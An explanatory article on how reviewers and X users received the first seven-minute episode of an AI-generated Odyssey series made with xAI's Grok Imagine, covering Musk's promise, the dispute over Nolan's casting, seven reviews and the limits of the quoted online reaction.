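# Critical and online reception of the first episode of Grok Imagine's AI-generated Odyssey

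## The promise, the release and what the episode shows

On 23 October 2026 the X account of Grok Imagine, an image and video generator from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, posted a seven-minute AI-generated video as the first episode of an *Odyssey* series. The *Odyssey* is a Greek epic poem, roughly 2,800 years old and traditionally credited to Homer. It follows Odysseus, king of Ithaca, on his long journey home from the Trojan War. Three months before the episode, Musk had promised a full-length AI film of the poem as an answer to Christopher Nolan's *The Odyssey*, then in cinemas. Most of the reviewers and X users who commented on the episode disliked it, though several granted that AI pictures had improved.

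### The promise and the quarrel behind it

Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla and owns X, made his promise at about 10:40 p.m. on Tuesday 21 July 2026. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk says Grok is making a 'historically accurate' AI Odyssey movie* (2026) dates the post to 22 July, probably because of a time-zone difference. According to Raw Story's *'Low odds'* (2026), Musk wrote that "before this year ends" Grok Imagine would make "a full-length movie of The Odyssey" that would be "historically accurate and true to the art of Homer". The length and the deadline are easy to check. Historical accuracy and faithfulness to Homer are less precise conditions, and they can conflict, since a film could follow Homer closely and still get the Bronze Age wrong.

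The idea seems to have come quickly. Gizmodo reported that ten minutes before the promise, Musk had replied "I'm down" to an X user who wanted him to fund a $100 million adaptation directed by Mel Gibson. Musk shared a three-minute clip made with Grok alongside the promise, and the clip also got poor reviews.

Musk had been attacking Nolan's film for months, mostly over its casting. Nolan had cast Lupita Nyong'o, who is Black, as both Helen of Troy and her sister Clytemnestra, and Elliot Page, a trans actor, as Sinon, the Greek who persuades the Trojans to accept the wooden horse. Il Post's *L'Odissea di Musk non convince nemmeno il suo chatbot* (2026) reports that Musk thought Nyong'o's skin colour broke with the traditional picture of the characters, and that he called Nolan racist against white people. Raw Story quotes him calling the casting "racist against the Greek people and their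 cultural heritage". In another post he claimed that Nolan had "desecrated the Odyssey" to become eligible for an Academy Award. RedShark News dismissed that theory, calling the eligibility standards a low bar.

Il Post concludes that by accuracy Musk meant the casting more than the poem, and notes that every character in the episode is white. This is an interpretation of his motives, but the order of events supports it, since he complained about the actors before he promised accuracy. TechRadar's *Elon Musk tried to prove Grok could beat Christopher Nolan* also puts casting at the centre of his objections and calls the project's origin ugly. Some of the harshest reviews are therefore judging two separate things, the seven minutes of video and an argument about race and gender.

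Musk also invited comparison with an unusually successful film. Variety India noted that he spoke up again only after Nolan's film had opened and begun to break box-office records. The film won praise for its practical effects and real locations, and by late October it had taken $1.79 billion worldwide, according to *Elon Musk promised an AI epic to rival Christopher Nolan’s film* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). GamesRadar+'s *Christopher Nolan can rest easy* ranks it as the highest-grossing R-rated film ever and the most successful of Nolan's career.

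### Doubts in July, and the term "AI slop"

The morning after Musk's promise, an X user asked Grok, the chatbot that his company xAI builds into X, about the chances of such a film. Grok gave "low odds" for a feature by 31 December, in a reply that Raw Story reproduces. It said that short scenes and dialogue clips were already impressive, but that more than 90 minutes of continuous, coherent story would be much harder technically. It added that a finished film might score between 80 and 88 on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, a guess that now looks generous. The reply is not evidence of xAI's production plans, but its forecast for the schedule was more cautious than Musk's. Tom's Guide also wrote that AI tools could already produce impressive short clips, but that a coherent feature was a far bigger challenge.

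Others had also made up their minds about the quality. A film editor who posts on the social network Bluesky as mtsw predicted that the result would be bad in "one overwhelmingly predictable way", because it would be AI slop, a dismissive term for AI-made content seen as shoddy, generic and careless. *Musks AI-genererede serie baseret på "Odysseen" får kritik af anmeldere* (2026), from the Danish newspaper B.T., defines the term as AI-generated content of low quality.

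Calling something "slop" describes where it came from and judges its quality. In July, mtsw could only have been reasoning from the origin, since the film did not yet exist. Il Post applied the word in October, citing unnatural movement, unconvincing faces and wooden dialogue, which viewers can check against the video. The summary line of Euronews' *'Pure garbage'* (2026) uses "AI slop clip" as a plain description of the video. Reviewers and X users who call the episode slop may therefore mean different things.

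### What Grok Imagine is

Grok Imagine is a video generator from xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot. A user types a prompt describing what should appear and can add pictures or existing footage. The tool returns a short video clip with sound, which can include dialogue, effects and music, according to *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*. xAI opened the tool to the public in 2025, and the last update before the episode came in July 2026. SpaceX has owned xAI since February 2026, so some coverage uses the name "SpaceXAI".

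Grok Imagine is a mass-market product, and most of what people make with it has nothing to do with cinema. When version 1.0 came out in February, xAI said the tool had generated 1.245 billion videos in the previous 30 days (TechSpot, 2026). Paying subscribers can switch on a "spicy mode" for sexual content, which had drawn criticism well before the tool was associated with the Odyssey.

Grok Imagine's clips last only seconds, so to make a seven-minute story, people have to write many prompts, discard the failures, choose among the remaining clips and edit them together. *Grok dévoile les 7 premières minutes de son Odyssée* (Loupia, 2026) credits the director Dev Walker and the company Wonder Studios with assembling the episode from Grok Imagine footage. "AI-generated" is a fair label for the images, but people decided which ones to keep and in what order.

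The release post named the people who made the episode, which complicates some of the reviews. Musk had written that Grok Imagine "will make" the film, as though the software were the filmmaker. Caldon (2026) also leaves out the human makers, declaring in *A road to nowhere*, a hostile essay in the University of Warwick's student newspaper, that nobody made it. The release post did not name a screenwriter, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the dialogue and plot came from people and how much from a language model.

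### The contest and the release

On 17 August, before the episode appeared, X opened a contest for scenes from the *Odyssey* made with Grok Imagine, with prizes of $100,000, $50,000 and $25,000, Il Post reports. According to the brief quoted by GamesRadar+, entries should show "what Grok Imagine's video and voice capabilities can do". The top prize went to a video that TechRadar's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI contest awards $100k to ‘historically accurate’ version* mocks for its three-eyed Cyclops and failures of basic physics. That video is easy to confuse with the episode, but the two appear to be separate productions, and accounts of the episode's scenes mention no Cyclops.

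The episode followed on Friday 23 October. The post invited people to "Watch Episode 1 of our Odyssey series made with Grok Imagine", asked them to comment if they wanted a full breakdown of how it was done, and described the work as a creative collaboration with Wonder Studios and Walker. Wonder Studios announced it separately with the line "Homer didn't have Grok. We do." Hawking (2026), in *Elon Musk’s AI-Generated ‘Odyssey’ Is Here to Save Western Civilization*, reproduces the post in full and answers the studio's line with "Yeah. It shows." Musk shared the episode with his followers. The post had 7.6 million views by the evening of 27 October, according to B.T., though that figure doesn't measure how many people watched all seven minutes.

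Quiroz-Gutierrez describes Walker as a filmmaker who specialises in AI. The filmmaker Justin Hackney and the entrepreneur Xavier Collins founded Wonder Studios in 2025, aiming to make it the A24 of AI production. A24 is the American independent company behind *Moonlight* and *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, so the ambition is artistic prestige as well as volume. The studio says on its website that it has more than $15 million from investors, including unnamed individuals from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Because the episode was made by specialists with financial backing, it is harder to dismiss as a beginner's misuse of the tool. The time and budget they had for it are not public.

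Il Post regards the project as an obvious advertisement for Grok Imagine. The post's offer to explain the method supports this view, since it is aimed at people who might use the software. Hawking objects that the video had to be more than a technical demonstration, because Musk had presented the project as a rival to Hollywood. Both descriptions fit, so the episode needs to show shots that customers would like to be able to make and also hold an audience, as a rival to Nolan must.

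### The seven minutes

The story begins as the Greeks gather to attack Troy, and Odysseus does not want to go. Il Post lists his attempts to stay out of the fighting and a threat to his son, Telemachus, who is presumably the baby Hawking mentions. Odysseus slams a table in anger. The Greeks shout for vengeance.

His wife, Penelope, settles the matter by calling him "my love" and telling him he must go to war, although he does not want to. She also starts to weave, which recalls Homer's poem, where she holds off her suitors by promising to choose one when she finishes her weaving, then secretly unpicking it at night.

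The episode then shows the voyage to Troy, during which a man Hawking describes as a cocky joker is sick over the side of the ship. A battle follows, intercut with shots of Telemachus at home. He is now old enough to be learning to fight, so years have evidently passed since the farewell. The characters speak modern English throughout.

Hawking found no coherent narrative connecting these moments, only shots that hint at a story, and compared the episode to a trailer or the introduction to a video game. His tone is scornful from the first line, but his list of scenes matches the two calmer summaries. GamesRadar+ describes the outward journey and a battle, and Il Post describes the reluctance, the threat and the weaving. The episode fits a farewell, a sea crossing, a battle and a childhood into seven minutes, which leaves little room for any scene to develop.

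The accounts mention no monsters, witches or gods. The episode is a prologue that ends before Odysseus begins the journey home, which is the subject of the poem.

### A film, or a series

Musk promised a movie, but the Grok Imagine account posted an episode of a series, and the people behind it have not explained how the two relate. The series may have replaced the film, or the episodes may be parts of a film to be joined together later. Press writers differed on this, mostly without noticing. GamesRadar+ wrote of the opening seven minutes of *The Odyssey*, and Loupia's headline also refers to the first seven minutes, as if the rest were coming. Hawking treated the switch to episodes as a retreat from the promise. The difference affects how severe a review should be, because a slow, fragmentary opening is a smaller fault in a two-hour film than in an episode meant to bring viewers back for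 the next.

The episode is about eight per cent as long as a 90-minute feature, and 90 minutes was the low end of what the Grok chatbot assumed in July. Reaching that length would take another twelve episodes of the same size. The first came out 94 days after the promise, although Walker and Wonder Studios may have started late or may already have more footage.

On 27 October Il Post reported that the makers had announced neither the number of episodes nor any dates for the next ones, and Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that the release post gave no total. When Caldon's essay appeared on 9 November, the seven-minute short was still the only episode available. As of 5 December, the makers appear to have released no second episode and announced no date for one. Musk's deadline is 31 December 2026, and meeting it would now take more than 80 further minutes of finished film in under four weeks.

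## What reviewers who watched it found

At least seven writers watched the episode and reviewed it between 25 October and 9 November 2026. All seven judged it poor, though some were bored and others furious. Several liked the pictures, and one thought a few moments could pass for real film. Their complaints were mostly about the people on screen, the pace and the story.

### The reviews and their verdicts

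TechCrunch, an American technology news site, published its review on 25 October. Within hours, the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (ifeng) summarised it in detail in *Grok发布AI《奥德赛》七分钟短片，外媒称缺乏艺术性* (2026). The summary is better evidence of what the reviewer noticed than of the review's exact words. The reviewer had expected something worse and found the episode more impressive than other videos Musk had recently posted, but thought it lacked artistry, inspiration and human warmth. The reviewer could hardly imagine wanting another seven minutes, let alone a feature film.

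Three more reviews followed on 26 October. In *Grok’s AI-generated Odyssey series is seven minutes of nothing happening beautifully*, published on the technology site Digital Trends, Vargas (2026) credited Grok Imagine with convincing ancient landscapes but faulted the faces and performances. Bradley Russell, a senior entertainment writer at GamesRadar+, told readers he had watched the episode so that they didn't have to. He spent one sentence on its faults and praised nothing. Hawking wrote a longer review for Gizmodo, full of contempt for Musk and his admirers, and concluded that the episode was "not a good film in the slightest".

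The most detailed review is Alexander (2026), *Musks Odyssee is 7 minuten AI-slop waar Homerus van zou vloeken*, which the Belgian site De FilmBlog published in Dutch on 28 October. The title means roughly that Musk's Odyssey is seven minutes of AI slop that would make Homer curse. Alexander called the direction a total disaster and gave reasons, many of them specific enough to check against the video.

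The last two reviews are closer to essays. In an opinion piece for TechRadar on 2 November, Eric Hal Schwartz called the episode "a spectacular failure" and said that its origins made it worse. Caldon, writing on 9 November, thought it so obviously terrible that readers did not need him to say so, but he also listed about eight faults.

### Faces, listeners and speech

Alexander first writes that while one character talks, the others stand still, stare into the distance and wait for their cue, without interrupting or moving an eyebrow.

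This is a serious fault because film actors do much of their acting while listening. The early scenes are about persuading Odysseus to go to war. If his face stays the same while others press him, viewers can't see him change his mind, however good the lines are.

Caldon similarly describes people who move strangely or stand a little too still, and single facial features that stay fixed while everything around them moves. Alexander saw whole listeners freeze, so the two may have had different shots in mind. Viewers can look for both problems by watching the rest of the frame instead of the speaker.

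Alexander also noticed that much of the dialogue plays over shots of the back of the speaker's head, which avoids having to match lips to words. He calls this a trick rather than directing. That is harsh, since directors with human actors use the same framing when they need to replace a line after filming. The framing may also have made another flaw more visible, because a shot over the speaker's shoulder usually shows the listener's face, and in this episode it is the listeners who freeze.

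GamesRadar+ described the "AI actors" as "uncanny", and Caldon used the same word for the way faces move. The word describes something that looks almost human but is slightly wrong in a way that unsettles people. This is a viewer's reaction, so other viewers may not share it, but they can't prove it wrong. Hawking joked about the same reaction, mildly by his standards, when he called the baby "only vaguely terrifying".

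Alexander says the skin on the faces looks smoothed and the teeth are too white for an age without dentists. He also thinks Odysseus looks too grey for a man of 35 at most. These details are easy to see in the video, but they are weak evidence against AI in particular, because human actors in historical films also often have perfect teeth or are the wrong age for their roles.

Three reviewers had trouble telling the characters apart. Vargas called the faces interchangeable, TechCrunch's reviewer described one bearded face after another, and Alexander complained of beards in brown tunics. Alexander added that Odysseus is the only character named aloud, so a viewer who doesn't know Homer has to guess who the others are. A few lines of dialogue could have introduced Penelope or Telemachus by name without any change to the faces.

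The most widespread complaints are about speech. GamesRadar+ wrote of "stilted line deliveries", and Vargas called the performances robotic. Caldon found the speech over-enunciated and emotionless. According to 凤凰网, TechCrunch's reviewer thought each bearded face was shouting a stiff line, and joked that the script made Nolan's dialogue sound like Shakespeare. Il Post had made a similar complaint.

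GamesRadar+ and Caldon objected to how the characters say their lines, while the Shakespeare joke is about the lines themselves. Delivery can make a line sound better or worse than it is written, so it is hard to tell from the finished video how much to blame each. The clearest evidence about the writing is in the lines Hawking picked out, such as the cry of "vengeance!", which human actors could do little to improve.

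Alexander reports that the characters' British accents shift from region to region between scenes. If he is right, the episode fails to keep a character's voice the same from one shot to the next, which is a continuity error just as a change of costume would be. TechCrunch's reviewer also noticed British accents, in the narration, but said only that they recalled fantasy video games and ordinary Hollywood epics of the past 25 years.

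### Ships, mud and wide shots

Hawking found the landscapes realistic but the wide shots "a bit ropey". He didn't say what was wrong with them, and no other reviewer criticized the wide shots in general.

Alexander's account of the fleet may be an example of what Hawking meant. At one point, he writes, a row of ships moves forward in a perfectly straight line, like toy boats, with the oars motionless as if the ships had engines. He also says that movement in the episode has the underwater feel typical of AI video, and that the sail blows to the left while the water runs to the right.

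The observation about the motionless oars is stronger than the one about the sail. When a ship runs before the wind, its sail swells towards the bow and the water appears to stream towards the stern, so the two should go in opposite directions on screen. A viewer would need to check which way the ship is heading before calling the shot wrong. Wind could also explain why the ships move without rowing, but a crew under sail would normally pull the oars in.

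TechCrunch's reviewer was much more impressed by the sailing scenes, and thought that at some moments someone who didn't know the background might believe these were real actors on a real sea. This doesn't contradict Alexander, who was describing particular shots and probably looking for mistakes. Water, light and wood can look photographic for a few seconds even when the fleet moves as no real fleet would, and a viewer following the story may miss this more easily than a reviewer counting ships.

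Alexander counted eighteen ships and objected that Odysseus should have twelve. He also objected that the ships look Viking and the shields are iron. These historical objections matter because Musk had promised accuracy, but they don't show that the images are badly made.

He also disliked the colours. He expected sun and white marble and got what he calls a Scandinavian November day, with brown tunics on brown floors under a brown sky. Mud covers the men, including their faces, but the women and children stay clean. His preference for sunshine is a matter of taste, and white marble is more typical of Classical Greece than of the Bronze Age centuries earlier. His criticism of the clean women is fairer, because people who live in the same muddy place should look as if they do.

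Several reviewers found the episode familiar. Hawking and TechCrunch's reviewer were both reminded of video games, and Alexander's tags for his review include *Game of Thrones*, *The Northman* and the director Zack Snyder. Reminding viewers of Hollywood counts against a project that set out to offer something more faithful than Hollywood, though it doesn't make the images technically worse.

### Pacing

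TechCrunch's reviewer began checking how much time was left within the first three and a half minutes, before the episode was half over, despite having stayed attentive through Nolan's film, which lasts almost three hours. 凤凰网 attributes this to the narrator's seemingly endless account of the background, followed by characters who arrived one after another to shout their lines. The reviewer found no momentum and no room to breathe.

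Other reviewers were bored by different parts of the episode. GamesRadar+ thought that the battle "might send you to sleep". Hawking compared it to the kind of game introduction that players skip halfway through their first viewing. Vargas put "nothing happening" in his headline, and Caldon found no pacing at all.

Alexander seems to say the opposite, complaining that the picture cuts constantly and zooms in on everything, including things that don't deserve it. He writes that the maker apparently didn't know a shot may last longer than three seconds. He suspects the quick cutting was meant to stop viewers from finding more mistakes.

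Both complaints can be true. If no shot ran past three seconds, the episode would contain at least 140 shots, but it could still be dull if few of them told the viewer anything new. Pace depends on how quickly viewers learn something that matters, such as what Odysseus stands to lose or what he will do next. Action films often cut every few seconds and hold their audience because each shot answers a question or raises one. By these accounts, the episode's story develops slowly despite the quick cuts.

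Alexander is guessing when he suspects that the quick cutting was meant to hide errors. It would hide them, but trailers are normally cut this way too, and both he and Hawking compared the episode to a trailer, so the makers may simply have wanted that style. The number of shots can be checked against the video, though whether the battle is boring is a matter of opinion.

Only TechCrunch's reviewer complains at length about the narration, which explains the background in voice-over before the characters act. Of these complaints, this one is most clearly about a choice by the people who made the episode. A human crew with real actors could have made the same choice, and the reviewer could have found the result just as boring.

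### Storytelling

Hawking criticises the story as a string of "portentous shots". When Odysseus slams the table, for example, the viewer recognises the emotion at once but learns little about what caused it or what it will lead to.

Alexander describes the same gaps from the point of view of someone who doesn't know the poem. The episode jumps from army camps to battles, and from a baby on a muddy field to a boy learning to fight. Unlike the other reviewers, he mentions the small wooden horse that Penelope gives Odysseus for their son before Odysseus leaves. Only viewers who already know the legend will connect this toy with the wooden horse that ends the Trojan War.

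The long narration makes more sense if the shots only hint at events, because a narrator then has to supply the facts that connect them. Viewers learn the plot from the narrator while the pictures set the mood, and they rarely see a character make a decision that advances the story. TechCrunch's reviewer found no reason to care about anyone or anything on screen, as one would expect from a story told this way.

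Hawking overstates his case when he denies that the episode has a coherent narrative. He finds the contrast between Telemachus's training and the fighting at Troy insultingly obvious, but it still conveys a recognisable narrative idea, that a son grows up and learns to fight while his father is away at war. Hawking's own examples show that the episode has a story, though a thin and heavily signalled one.

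Caldon goes further and says the episode has no characters, narrative or propulsion at all. He also complains of "incoherent geography", which in film criticism usually means that viewers can't tell where people and places are in relation to each other. He gives no example, and no other reviewer mentions this. The battle would be a good place to check, since viewers should be able to tell which side is which and who is advancing.

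Some of these faults may come from trying to cover years in seven minutes. A film that short can be clear if it stays with one event, and the argument between Odysseus and the men who want him to fight would have been enough. The broader story the makers chose would have been difficult for any cast, human or AI-generated.

### What the reviewers praised

Vargas, Hawking and TechCrunch's reviewer all praise the episode's images. The other four of the seven reviews contain no praise for any scene or image in the passages where they give their verdict.

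TechCrunch's reviewer gave the most generous assessment, writing that some sailing moments could pass for real film and that individual shots simulate reality reasonably well. According to 凤凰网, the reviewer objected to the shots taken together. With a restraint rare in this argument, the reviewer also admitted to being unable to judge the historical accuracy.

Vargas accepted that the tool can create ancient landscapes and used the word "beautifully" in his headline, though the headline's joke is that nothing happens. This puts him at odds with Alexander, who saw mud in the same scenery, although a landscape can be convincing and still strike a viewer as drab.

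Hawking granted that the episode shows how far AI video has come since its comic early attempts only a couple of years ago, noting its realistic landscapes and the right number of fingers on every hand. His tone is sarcastic, and correct fingers are a very low standard for a rival to Nolan, but they are a real improvement because extra fingers were once among the easiest ways to recognise an AI image. His concession is also more believable because he plainly had no wish to flatter Musk.

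Alexander came close to praise when he said the makers had cleverly got round the problem of lip movement. GamesRadar+ offered no praise and questioned the word "footage", adding "if you want to call it that". Caldon regards the absence of a human author as the main fault, so his argument rules out praise.

Nearly all the praise is for things a viewer can judge in a single shot, such as a coastline, a stretch of sea or a hand. Most of the complaints are about flaws that take longer to notice. A viewer needs several seconds to notice that a character stays still while listening, more than one scene to hear an accent change, and minutes to see that the story isn't developing.

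### How much the reviews overlap

The reviews agree most in their complaints about speech, boredom and faces. The last column shows how to check each complaint against the video.

| Complaint | Who made it | What a viewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Stiff or lifeless speech | TechCrunch (via 凤凰网), Vargas, GamesRadar+, Caldon, Il Post | Partly: stress and rhythm are audible, but "stiff" is a judgement |
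| Slow or boring | TechCrunch, Vargas, GamesRadar+, Hawking, Caldon | No, this depends on the viewer |
| Strange or unconvincing faces | GamesRadar+, Alexander, Caldon, Il Post | Partly: smooth skin and fixed features are visible, but unease is personal |
| Little or no story | TechCrunch, Hawking, Alexander, Caldon | Partly: ask someone who doesn't know Homer to retell it |
| Characters hard to tell apart | TechCrunch, Vargas, Alexander | Yes: pause on a face and try to name the character |
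| Unnatural movement | Alexander, Caldon, Il Post | Yes, shot by shot |
| People too still | Alexander, Caldon | Yes: watch the listeners |
| Resembles a trailer | Hawking, Alexander | No, this is a comparison |
| Overlong narration | TechCrunch | Its length, yes |
| Weak wide shots | Hawking | Only in part, since he names no defect |
| Very short shots | Alexander | Yes: count the cuts |
| Accents that change between scenes | Alexander | Yes, by ear |
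| Mouths hidden during dialogue | Alexander | Yes |
| Ships moving with still oars | Alexander | Yes |
| Confusing geography | Caldon | Yes, with a sketch of who stands where |

A complaint that only one reviewer made is not necessarily weaker. Alexander made the most such complaints because he wrote the most about individual shots, and anyone can check the video for a shifting accent or a motionless oar. Five of the seven reviewers were bored, which is an opinion but still a bad sign for something meant to entertain.

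The reviews are also less independent than the table may suggest, because they appeared over sixteen days and later writers could read earlier ones. Caldon links to a Guardian article of 27 October about the poor reviews, so he had probably seen some of the complaints before he wrote his own. The four reviews from 25 and 26 October are the safest to count separately. Even among those, three writers complained about speech and all four complained about boredom.

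### How far to trust the reviews

Seven reviews is a small number, and international coverage made it look larger. On 28 October, Hartung (2026), in *Anmelderne slagter Elon Musks AI-udgave af Odysseen*, told Danish readers that reviewers were savaging the episode, and quoted a verdict that it was as meaningless as a screensaver. The same day, Lenta.ru's *Критики разгромили снятую Илоном Маском назло Нолану «Одиссею»* (2026) reported devastating reviews by foreign critics. 김 (2026), in *일론 머스크가 만든 AI 영화 ‘오디세이’ 베일 벗었다... 평론가들 반응 보니*, described scathing criticism from industry experts and the public for the South Korean site Insight. These articles show how far the bad reviews spread, but they report other people's judgements, so including them in the count would count some reviewers twice.

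"Pure garbage", perhaps the best-known verdict on the episode, comes from a Euronews headline about online ridicule. The phrase doesn't appear in Hawking's, Alexander's or Caldon's reviews.

Most of the seven reviewers write for general technology or entertainment sites. TechCrunch, Digital Trends, Gizmodo and TechRadar cover technology, and GamesRadar+ covers games, films and television. Only Alexander and Caldon wrote for film pages, one on a blog and the other in a student newspaper. None of the seven is a critic from a major newspaper or film trade magazine. This matters more for judgements of editing and performance than for complaints about frozen faces, which need no training to see. In judging editing and performance, an experienced critic might have separated a fault in the script from a fault in the image.

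All seven reviewers also knew that AI had made the pictures and that Musk had promoted them, which can change how people judge a work. TechCrunch's reviewer partly acknowledged this, saying that some shots might fool a person who didn't know. Nobody tested the effect by showing the episode to viewers who didn't know about either.

Several of the reviewers were hostile to Musk before they watched the episode. Gizmodo had written in July that his involvement "simply would not make any movie better", though the same article allowed that he could finance a good film if he left the work to good directors. In October Hawking imagined Musk giving a Nazi salute from a Cybertruck, the pickup made by his company Tesla. Hawking also called Penelope a "dutiful tradwife", internet slang for a woman who embraces a traditional domestic role, and said that the intended audience was as "dumb as a rock". Unlike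 these comments, his remarks on landscapes, fingers and the structure of the scenes describe what is on screen, and they don't depend on the insults.

TechRadar's review is harder to separate into judgments about the episode's quality and the reasons for making it. Schwartz addressed both when he wrote that the first seven minutes make a case for leaving films to people who care about stories instead of "petty bigotries". A reader can share his anger over the attacks on Nyong'o and Page and still want to know whether the episode would be any good if somebody else had commissioned it.

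TechCrunch's reviewer wasn't neutral either, and remarked that all the characters seemed to have skin colours Musk would approve of. But the reviewer also said the pictures were better than expected, though the episode as a whole was boring. A critic who only wanted to confirm a dislike of Musk would have had no reason to mention the good shots, so this is probably the most useful of the seven verdicts for someone who hasn't seen the episode.

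The comparison with Nolan's film makes the verdicts harsher. His film involved thousands of people and was shot in six countries, and De FilmBlog had given it four and a half stars in July. Almost any seven-minute short would look poor beside it. A low-budget short with human actors would be a fairer test of what the makers achieved, but Musk had chosen the comparison himself, and reviewers were entitled to use it. Some of them criticized Nolan's film too. TechCrunch's reviewer made fun of his dialogue, and Caldon found the film over-edited and disliked Robert Pattinson's performance.

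Caldon objects to the episode on principle, and better pictures would not answer his objection. He forgives Nolan's faults because only people could have produced them. He argues that AI work leaves nothing to discuss because it can never inspire differing opinions or interpretations. The other reviewers' disagreements are evidence against that claim. Vargas found beauty in images that looked like brown mud to Alexander, and TechCrunch's reviewer was pleasantly surprised by shots of the sea, which Alexander thought moved like nothing in nature.

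## What users said on X, and how the makers answered

Most people who don't use X learned what its users thought of the episode from short news articles that quoted a few of them. Nearly all the quoted comments were hostile, and the headlines suggested a wider reaction than those few comments. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI-Generated Odyssey Faces Backlash After First Episode Is Released* (2026) described a backlash, and the headline of *Elon Musk Releases Episode 1 Of His "Historically Accurate" AI Version* (2026), on the fan site ComicBookMovie.com, ended with "The Internet Reacts".

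### Who wrote "pure garbage" and who wrote "AI slop"

David Mouriquand quoted the phrase "pure garbage" from users in the headline of his Euronews article on 26 October. According to the summary under the headline, many people online called the video "garbage" and an "utter waste of time and money like most of Musk Inc." The phrase "AI slop clip" in the same summary has no quotation marks, so it is Euronews's own wording.

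Many users may well have written "garbage", but the eleven-word phrase about time and money almost certainly comes from a single comment, since they are unlikely to have all chosen the same words. The end of the phrase is about Musk's companies, not the video.

The English article links to versions in twelve other languages. The French one, *"Pure camelote"* (2026), and the German one, *„Bloßer Müll“* (2026), went online within two minutes of it, so they are translations, not separate reporting. Both drop the word "slop" and call the video an AI clip. The French version uses *camelote* (cheap junk) in the headline and *daube* (a coarser word for rubbish) in the summary, where the English uses "garbage" both times. The thirteen versions make the reaction look more international than the comments behind it were.

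GamesRadar+ reported "widespread criticism in the comments" and quoted two words from users, "soulless" and "terrible". "Widespread" is the writer's own estimate. *Elon Musk zeigt die miserable KI-Version von Odyssey* (2026), on the German technology site mobiFlip, went further and reported unanimous agreement that the episode was absolute rubbish, though it supposed that a few Musk fans would be celebrating it anyway. At least one friendly comment had been on X for more than two days when the article appeared.

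### The comments in Fortune

The fullest account is by Quiroz-Gutierrez, a reporter at the American business magazine Fortune, who published it on 27 October. He writes that people ridiculed the episode for jarring transitions between scenes, plastic-looking characters and modern English dialogue. He then cites five users:

- One said it was still clear that AI had made the video.
- Another thought the film would have been better if people had made it the old-fashioned way.
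- A third said the hard cuts made it more obvious where different prompts had been used.
- A fourth made fun of Musk's promise of accuracy: "It supposed to be historically correct. Why are they talking in English?"
- The fifth was friendly, and saw "a lot of room for growth".

Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the first two opinions to "users" and "others", but links to only one post for each. None of the five comments, as he reports them, mentions plastic-looking characters, so he presumably saw that complaint in replies he didn't cite. The complaint fits what Alexander wrote about smoothed skin. The harshest phrases in the article are Fortune's own. The headline calls the episode a "seven-minute glitch", and Quiroz-Gutierrez sees in it a "stubborn chasm between Silicon Valley bravado and narrative craft".

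The release post named the tool, so the user who could still see that AI had made the video already knew that it had. The remark about the old-fashioned way can't be tested, because nobody has filmed this script with actors. The joke about English is aimed at Musk's promise, and someone could have written it after watching ten seconds.

People were already making jokes of that kind in July, when Mediaite's *Elon Musk Teases AI-Generated Odyssey to Take Down Chris Nolan’s ‘Woke’ Blockbuster* reported that critics were mocking the words "historically accurate" because the poem has a Cyclops in it. Some of the ridicule of the episode in October therefore continued the summer's argument.

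The ID number of each X post includes the time it was posted, so the links in the Fortune article show when four of the five users wrote. The fifth link, for the joke about English, is broken. The same method dates Musk's July promise to 10:41 p.m. Eastern time, which matches the reported time. The friendly comment was posted about three hours and twenty minutes after the episode. The three critical ones were posted more than two days after it, between Sunday evening and the early hours of Monday 26 October, Eastern time.

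At least two of those three users wrote after TechCrunch published its review, and they may have read it or heard about it. The timing doesn't prove that opinion turned against the episode over the weekend, because Quiroz-Gutierrez may have looked at the newest replies when he started work on the story.

### The remark about hard cuts

The comment about hard cuts is the most useful of the five because other people can check it against the video. A hard cut is a switch from one shot to the next without a fade or other effect. Nearly every film is full of them, so the user's complaint only makes sense if something changes at the cut that should have stayed the same, such as a face, the light or the sound of a voice.

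Anyone with the video can test the user's claim by choosing a scene set in one place and time, pausing on the last frame before a cut and the first frame after it, and noting what has changed besides the camera angle. If beards, clothes and shadows match across most of the cuts, the claim is wrong. Alexander made a similar complaint about the sound, saying that regional accents shift between scenes.

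The other half of the remark, that the cuts show where one prompt ended and another began, is harder to confirm. Loupia's article mentions 15-second clips, and seven minutes of video would need at least 28 of them. The quick cutting that Alexander described implies at least 140 shots. If both figures are roughly right, there are far more shots than the minimum number of clips. Only the people who made the episode know whether the editors used a few seconds from each of many clips or took several shots from a single clip. In the second case, many of the cuts would have nothing to do with a change of prompt.

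### The friendly comments

The friendly user quoted in Fortune conceded that the episode has a long way to go but predicted that AI video would improve. Quiroz-Gutierrez says some other users also called the project a good step forward for AI-generated video, despite its shortcomings. Neither he nor GamesRadar+ quotes anyone who enjoyed the story or wanted to see the next episode.

Such people may well exist, since Musk had many allies on X in his quarrel with Nolan. The New Daily (2026), an Australian news site, wrote in July that Musk had led a right-wing backlash against the film, and quoted him calling Nolan a "worm". Users who had joined in had a reason to welcome a rival version, whatever it looked like. Hawking mocked them as an "army full of weird nerds" but didn't quote any. Reporters may not think praise is worth printing if they expect it from fans.

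At least one writer in the press shared the milder view of the user in Fortune, who was more hopeful about the technology than about this use of it. In GeekTyrant's *Elon Musk Challenges Christopher Nolan With an AI-Generated THE ODYSSEY* (2026), Joey Paur found some of the landscapes impressive and the ships convincing, but didn't think the scenes made a compelling story. He thought independent filmmakers without a studio's money could use such tools to make ambitious films.

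### What nobody counted

The only published audience figure appears to be B.T.'s count of 7.6 million views. No news outlet seems to have reported the number of likes, or how many of the replies were hostile, so words like "widespread" and "many" are journalists' impressions. Several journalists formed the same impression independently, so it may be correct.

The quoted comments don't show how most viewers reacted. If one in a thousand of the 7.6 million views had led to a reply, there would have been 7,600 replies, but the fullest press account cites only five comments. Reporters also look for lines that are short, funny or cruel, so they are more likely to quote "soulless" than a user who found the episode fairly dull but liked the ships.

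A random sample of 400 replies would be enough to estimate the hostile share to within about five percentage points. The estimate would cover only people who replied, though, and viewers who watched for a minute and lost interest have little reason to reply.

The offer of a production breakdown probably also affected the mix of replies, since some are presumably requests for it from people who want to make similar videos. Those requests would add to the reply count without showing what the senders thought of the episode.

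X is also an odd place to measure opinion about Musk, because he owns it, many of his admirers are active there, and some of his critics prefer other networks. The film editor who predicted in July that the result would be slop, for example, posted that on Bluesky. The replies on X should therefore be kinder than the public as a whole, but reporters tend to quote insults, which makes the quotations harsher than the replies. Nobody has measured either effect, so there is no basis for assuming that they cancel out.

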